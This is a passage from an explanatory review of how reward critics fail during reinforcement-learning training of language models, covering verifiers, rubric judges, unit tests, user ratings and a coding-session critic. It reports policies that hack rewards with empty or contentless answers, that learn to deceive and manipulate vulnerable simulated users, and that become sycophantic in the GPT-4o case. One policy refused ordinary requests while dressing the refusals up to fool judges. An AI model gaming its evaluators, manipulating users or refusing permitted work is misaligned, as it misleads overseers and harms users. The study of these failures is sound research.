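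Choosing the right labels only partly explains CARE's advantage over random labelling. In the random condition, the other 80% of the problems kept their majority answers, including the wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues dropped those problems and trained on the random labels alone, the policy did better. Much of CARE's advantage may therefore come from discarding bad feedback, and leaving out doubtful labels also mattered in RLTHF. The reliable majority answers also helped, since removing them from CARE lowered every model's scores.

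### Proofs and other outside checks

A proof checker can replace purchased labels. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses the majority vote only to propose an answer, then tries to prove that answer in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If the proof succeeds, answers that match the proven one earn a reward. If it fails, the method withholds this reward from the majority and gives the group substitute rewards that average zero. The substitute rewards keep training stable but add no outside evidence.

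Gupta and Joshi report that training with Lean proofs as the critic matched training on true answers for three models, with averages over nine benchmarks of 35.40 and 35.56 in one case. The proofs can mislead because a model must first translate the question and answer into Lean, and a valid proof of a bad translation doesn't show that the original answer is right. The pipeline was right about 84.5% of the answers it accepted.

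Even a much weaker outside check can help if it only adjusts the vote. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Liao and colleagues in which only 25% to 39% of the answers accepted by a tool-based verifier were right. Giving those answers more weight beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while discarding the answers that the verifier rejected made results worse. A precision of 25% is still informative if, for example, only 10% of the policy's answers are right, because an accepted answer is then two and a half times as likely to be right as an average one. Giving accepted answers more weight can change the result of a close vote, and it keeps right answers that the verifier wrongly rejected.

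## Critic errors in ordinary training runs and deployed systems

In an ordinary training run, unlike an experiment where researchers plant an error in the critic, nobody knows which of the critic's verdicts are wrong. The reward rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the critic. To distinguish these cases, researchers also score the policy with a second critic that isn't used in training, and look for the point where the two scores diverge.

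### A verifier that improved on paper

Huang and colleagues made this comparison for mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and, at each checkpoint, had GPT-4o judge the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems. One of their verifiers was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that checked answers a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning it for this job had raised its precision on a fixed set of answers from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

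In training, the verifier's reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score for about 450 steps. Then the reward jumped, GPT-4o's score fell steeply, and accuracy on separate benchmarks collapsed. The policy had started to give answers with no mathematical content, and the verifier accepted them.

The best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone and 57.3% for the same verifier without fine-tuning. A developer who looked only at best checkpoints would have found the run slightly disappointing and missed the collapse.

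The version without fine-tuning was also easy to fool in direct tests, where four kinds of deceptive answer each succeeded more than 20% of the time. Yet the reward it gave during training stayed close to GPT-4o's score. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find these faults. A training run without this problem is therefore evidence only about that combination of policy and critic, and the same critic may fail with a stronger policy.

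A single training run may not reveal a critic's errors, because the outcome can depend on the random seed. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a policy against a judge returning only yes or no. Ten runs differed only in their random seeds, and five collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers. Fine-tuning the judge on the patterns it had wrongly accepted prevented these collapses, but a new search found other patterns that the improved judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

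Deterministic checkers can fail in the same way if they check only part of the task. In another study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a policy had to find a general rule behind some logical examples, but the checker tested only whether the examples got the right labels. The reward and the true score began to diverge at about step 250.

### Medical and scientific rubrics

When a model judges open-ended answers by a rubric, the reward can be the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts. In each domain, they did one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies, not used in training, evaluated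 the answers.

To measure what the policy was learning, the researchers compared consecutive checkpoints, 25 steps apart. They took the criteria that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the judge newly marks 100 equally weighted criteria as met and all three panel members reject 65, the share is 65%.

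| Training judge | Domain | Wrongly credited share |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave the same medical result, so a larger policy did not solve the problem.

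Part of the increase may come from how it is measured. Once a policy stops improving, most newly credited criteria come from small random changes in its answers, and the judge's mistakes are common among these criteria. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge improved until the end.

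The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Both sometimes accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited something the answer merely implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The proportions of these mistakes stayed nearly constant throughout training, so the policy apparently increasingly exploited weaknesses the judge already had and did not discover new ones.

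Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and computed each answer's average log-probability per token with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\left[\frac{\log \pi(y\mid x)}{|y|} - \frac{\log \pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})}{|y|}\right]$$

If such answers average −0.9 per token without the rubric and −0.7 with it, Δ is −0.2. A value near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time, so with a weak judge it could not be used to tell when to stop training. Δ and the panel's score were also correlated at 0.91 to 0.97, but the timing of the peaks is better evidence because any two curves that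 rise and then flatten will correlate strongly.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Problems remained even with a more accurate judge. The panel compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

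The rubrics help to explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead, so the policy wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. Judges' familiar bias towards padded answers cannot explain why the panel preferred the untrained model, because that bias would have favoured the policy's longer answers.

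HealthBench also gives 76.1% of its weight to things an answer should contain. This probably explains how the policy's HealthBench score could keep rising while its answers got worse according to judges without a rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once and used a panel of models as their reference. The difference between the weak and strong judges is large and appears in both domains, but smaller differences could come from chance or from mistakes that the whole panel shares. They did not rebalance the criteria and retrain, so the rubrics' weights correlate with the drop in quality but may not have caused it.

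### Policies that fool the evaluator too

A second judge detects exploitation only if the policy has not learned to fool it as well. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where the policy learned to fool both judges. They had GPT-OSS-120B, their "gold-standard" judge, score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. Each then supplied the rewards to train a policy with GRPO, and the gold-standard judge evaluated the trained policies.

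| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Gold-standard score after long training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold-standard judge's examples | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | High |

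Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, multiplied by 100. Agreement did not predict the outcome, since the two judges at about 86 produced opposite results. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the fall in the gold-standard score, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

Liu and colleagues found that copying the gold-standard judge's reasoning had not solved the problem, despite the good scores. They read 100 outputs from one resulting policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and surrounded the refusals with text that led judges to rate them highly. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the judge still failed to detect it.

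The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. In creative writing, it beat the benchmark's reference model 89.6% of the time, more often than Gemini 2.5 did. It scored only 39.1% on hard prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on those prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. Policies that started from two Qwen models did not reach this level, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model.

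A judge trained on another judge's reasoning probably inherits its blind spots, so answers that fool the copy also fool the original. The judge that learned to reason without those examples fits this explanation, because the policy trained against it scored well only with that judge. However, GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, so at least some of the weakness must be common to several models. The evaluator's size and different maker did not make it an independent check, and people discovered the failure only by reading the answers.

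### Leaky tests with little visible cost

Unit tests can accept wrong programs throughout a run without doing noticeable damage. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems, using the original tests in one set of runs and the much larger extra test suites in another. Both sets used five random seeds and 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, including a threshold of 1.5 percentage points for a harmful difference.

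The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out problems, the policies trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the others, with an upper bound of 0.75. Both sets of policies improved on the starting model.

The share of rewards that went to wrongly accepted programs was at its long-run level within the first few steps and did not grow, and the untrained model produced the same wrong outputs. This suggests that the tests kept rewarding mistakes the model already made, without training it to make more of them. As with programs A and C under the weak tests, a wrong program earned no more reward than a right one, so the policy had no incentive to prefer it. Each wrong program also passes the tests only for its own problem, whereas a word that causes a judge to accept wrong answers can earn a reward on every prompt.

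Both critics in this comparison are flawed, since the extra tests wrongly reject some correct programs, which may have held back the policies trained on them. Zhang also scored the held-out problems with the extra tests, which should favour the policies trained on those tests if it favours either group. The result covers small models and short training, though two other model families gave similar bounds.

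Developers can predict which tasks will produce rewards for incorrect programs. Zhang audited the tasks before training and found that how often each task's tests accepted incorrect programs had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the rewards such programs later earned. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the problem.

### Training on users' approval

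A product's users supply far more feedback than paid annotators, but they judge an answer by how it seems at the time. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

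Average scores and small samples can easily miss behaviour like this. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them. The users were simulated, so the study shows that the reward can produce this behaviour, but not how often it happens in real products.

The best-documented product case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

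The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A useful signal can change which answer scores higher, depending on its weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.14, but at 0.6 and 0.4 the flattering answer leads by 0.02. GRPO's standardisation would turn even that small lead into a full-sized advantage. OpenAI did not publish its weights or name its algorithm in this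 account.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small user test also went well, but it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also served as a critic in training. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, and has since promised to treat behaviour problems like this as a reason to block a launch and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

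This well-known case provides only limited evidence about user ratings. OpenAI does not report a run that kept the other changes but left out the ratings, and it describes its diagnosis as an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the combination may have caused the problem. OpenAI also chose what to disclose after a failure that users could see. It would not have published a comparable account of an update that used similar ratings without trouble, or with harm that nobody noticed, so outsiders cannot estimate how often such ratings cause problems.

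### A critic trained on real coding sessions

Coding tools offer another source of feedback, because developers keep some of the code that a model writes and delete the rest. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, used it to train a critic for OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. They divided about 38,000 conversations into 152,000 segments, each of which runs from a user's request to the point where the agent declares the work finished. The outcome they preferred is code survival:

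$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{lines from the segment in the final merged change}}{\text{all lines the segment added or modified}}$$

If the agent writes ten lines and two remain in the final version, survival is 0.2. Survival could distinguish the readable program A from the dense program B, which passes the same tests, if a user rewrites B before merging it. But users also delete good code when their plans change, so survival is a noisy sign of quality.

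Only 4% of the segments had a survival label, and 6% had a label for whether the project accepted the whole change. To use the rest, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 check every segment for 24 signs of trouble or the user's reaction, such as a misunderstood request, insufficient testing or visible frustration. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict these signs and, where available, the outcome.

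The critic distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones moderately well. Its AUC for survival, the probability that it scores a random successful segment above a random unsuccessful one, was 0.69. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks got 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The extra signs did not help with every outcome, and adding them lowered the AUC for accepted changes from 0.64 to 0.58.

Wang and colleagues then had the critic choose among eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified problem, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. They report results for the 148 problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed:

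| Way of choosing an attempt | Problems solved | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 57.9% | – |
| Critic's highest score | 73.8% | 8 |
| First attempt the critic scores above 0.5 | 17.7 points above random | 1.35 on average |

Reranking cannot change the result on the other 352 problems, where the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. The 15.9-point gain from reranking is therefore about 4.7 points over the full benchmark.

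Much of that gain also seems to come from choosing between the two models. The critic beat random choice by 14.8 points when it chose among four attempts from the mixed pool, but by only 3.9 points when all four came from Sonnet and 2.6 when all four came from Opus. A developer who uses a single model should expect a gain closer to the smaller figures.

Early stopping uses 83% fewer attempts than running all eight, but the gain from it is a poor test of how well a critic ranks attempts. The critic trained only on benchmark tasks gained 12.9 points with early stopping, even though it did 12.3 points worse than random when used to pick the best of eight.

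Wang and colleagues also used the critic to select training data. They fine-tuned a coding model on 3,673 segments chosen in one of three ways. The model solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified before fine-tuning, 46.2% after training on random segments, 47.8% after training on segments the critic chose, and 50.4% after training on segments whose code had survived completely. The critic's advantage over random selection is eight problems out of 500, so it could be chance, and selecting by actual code survival worked better. The critic selected data only once here. Reinforcement learning would give a policy many chances to find the critic's mistakes, and Wang and colleagues warn that relying on the critic's score alone could lead to reward hacking.

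### Which critics developers choose

For mathematics and code, many developers have preferred critics that run a fixed procedure. The usual example is DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, whose developers chose rules for reasoning problems partly because rules are harder to exploit than learned reward models. Huang and colleagues list Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, from the same year, among other projects that use rule-based checkers for mathematics. Such checkers are also inexpensive and need no human labels.

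Gupta and Joshi think DeepSeek's reason is sound but add that replacing rules with a judge is dangerous only if the policy can trigger the judge's false positives. The collapse under the fine-tuned mathematics verifier and the limited harm from the leaky tests fit this view.

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so developers use other critics, such as R1's preference-based reward models. In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI describes reward signals from a variety of sources and says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with its published rules for model behaviour. It does not say which critic judges each quality.

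The OpenHands team looks beyond tests when judging coding assistants because, in its view, a code change must also be easy to review and maintain, and it must save the user work.

Mahmoud and colleagues note that weak judges remain common in rubric-based training partly because strong ones are much more expensive. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the reasoning judge needed as many GPUs as the policy's training did, and training was about six times slower when answers were judged in pairs than when they were scored one at a time.

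Gupta and Joshi say that published descriptions of these critics often lack the detail outsiders need to reproduce the critics' errors. They recommend that researchers report false positives and false negatives separately, measured on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. They also recommend reporting a trusted score alongside the training reward.
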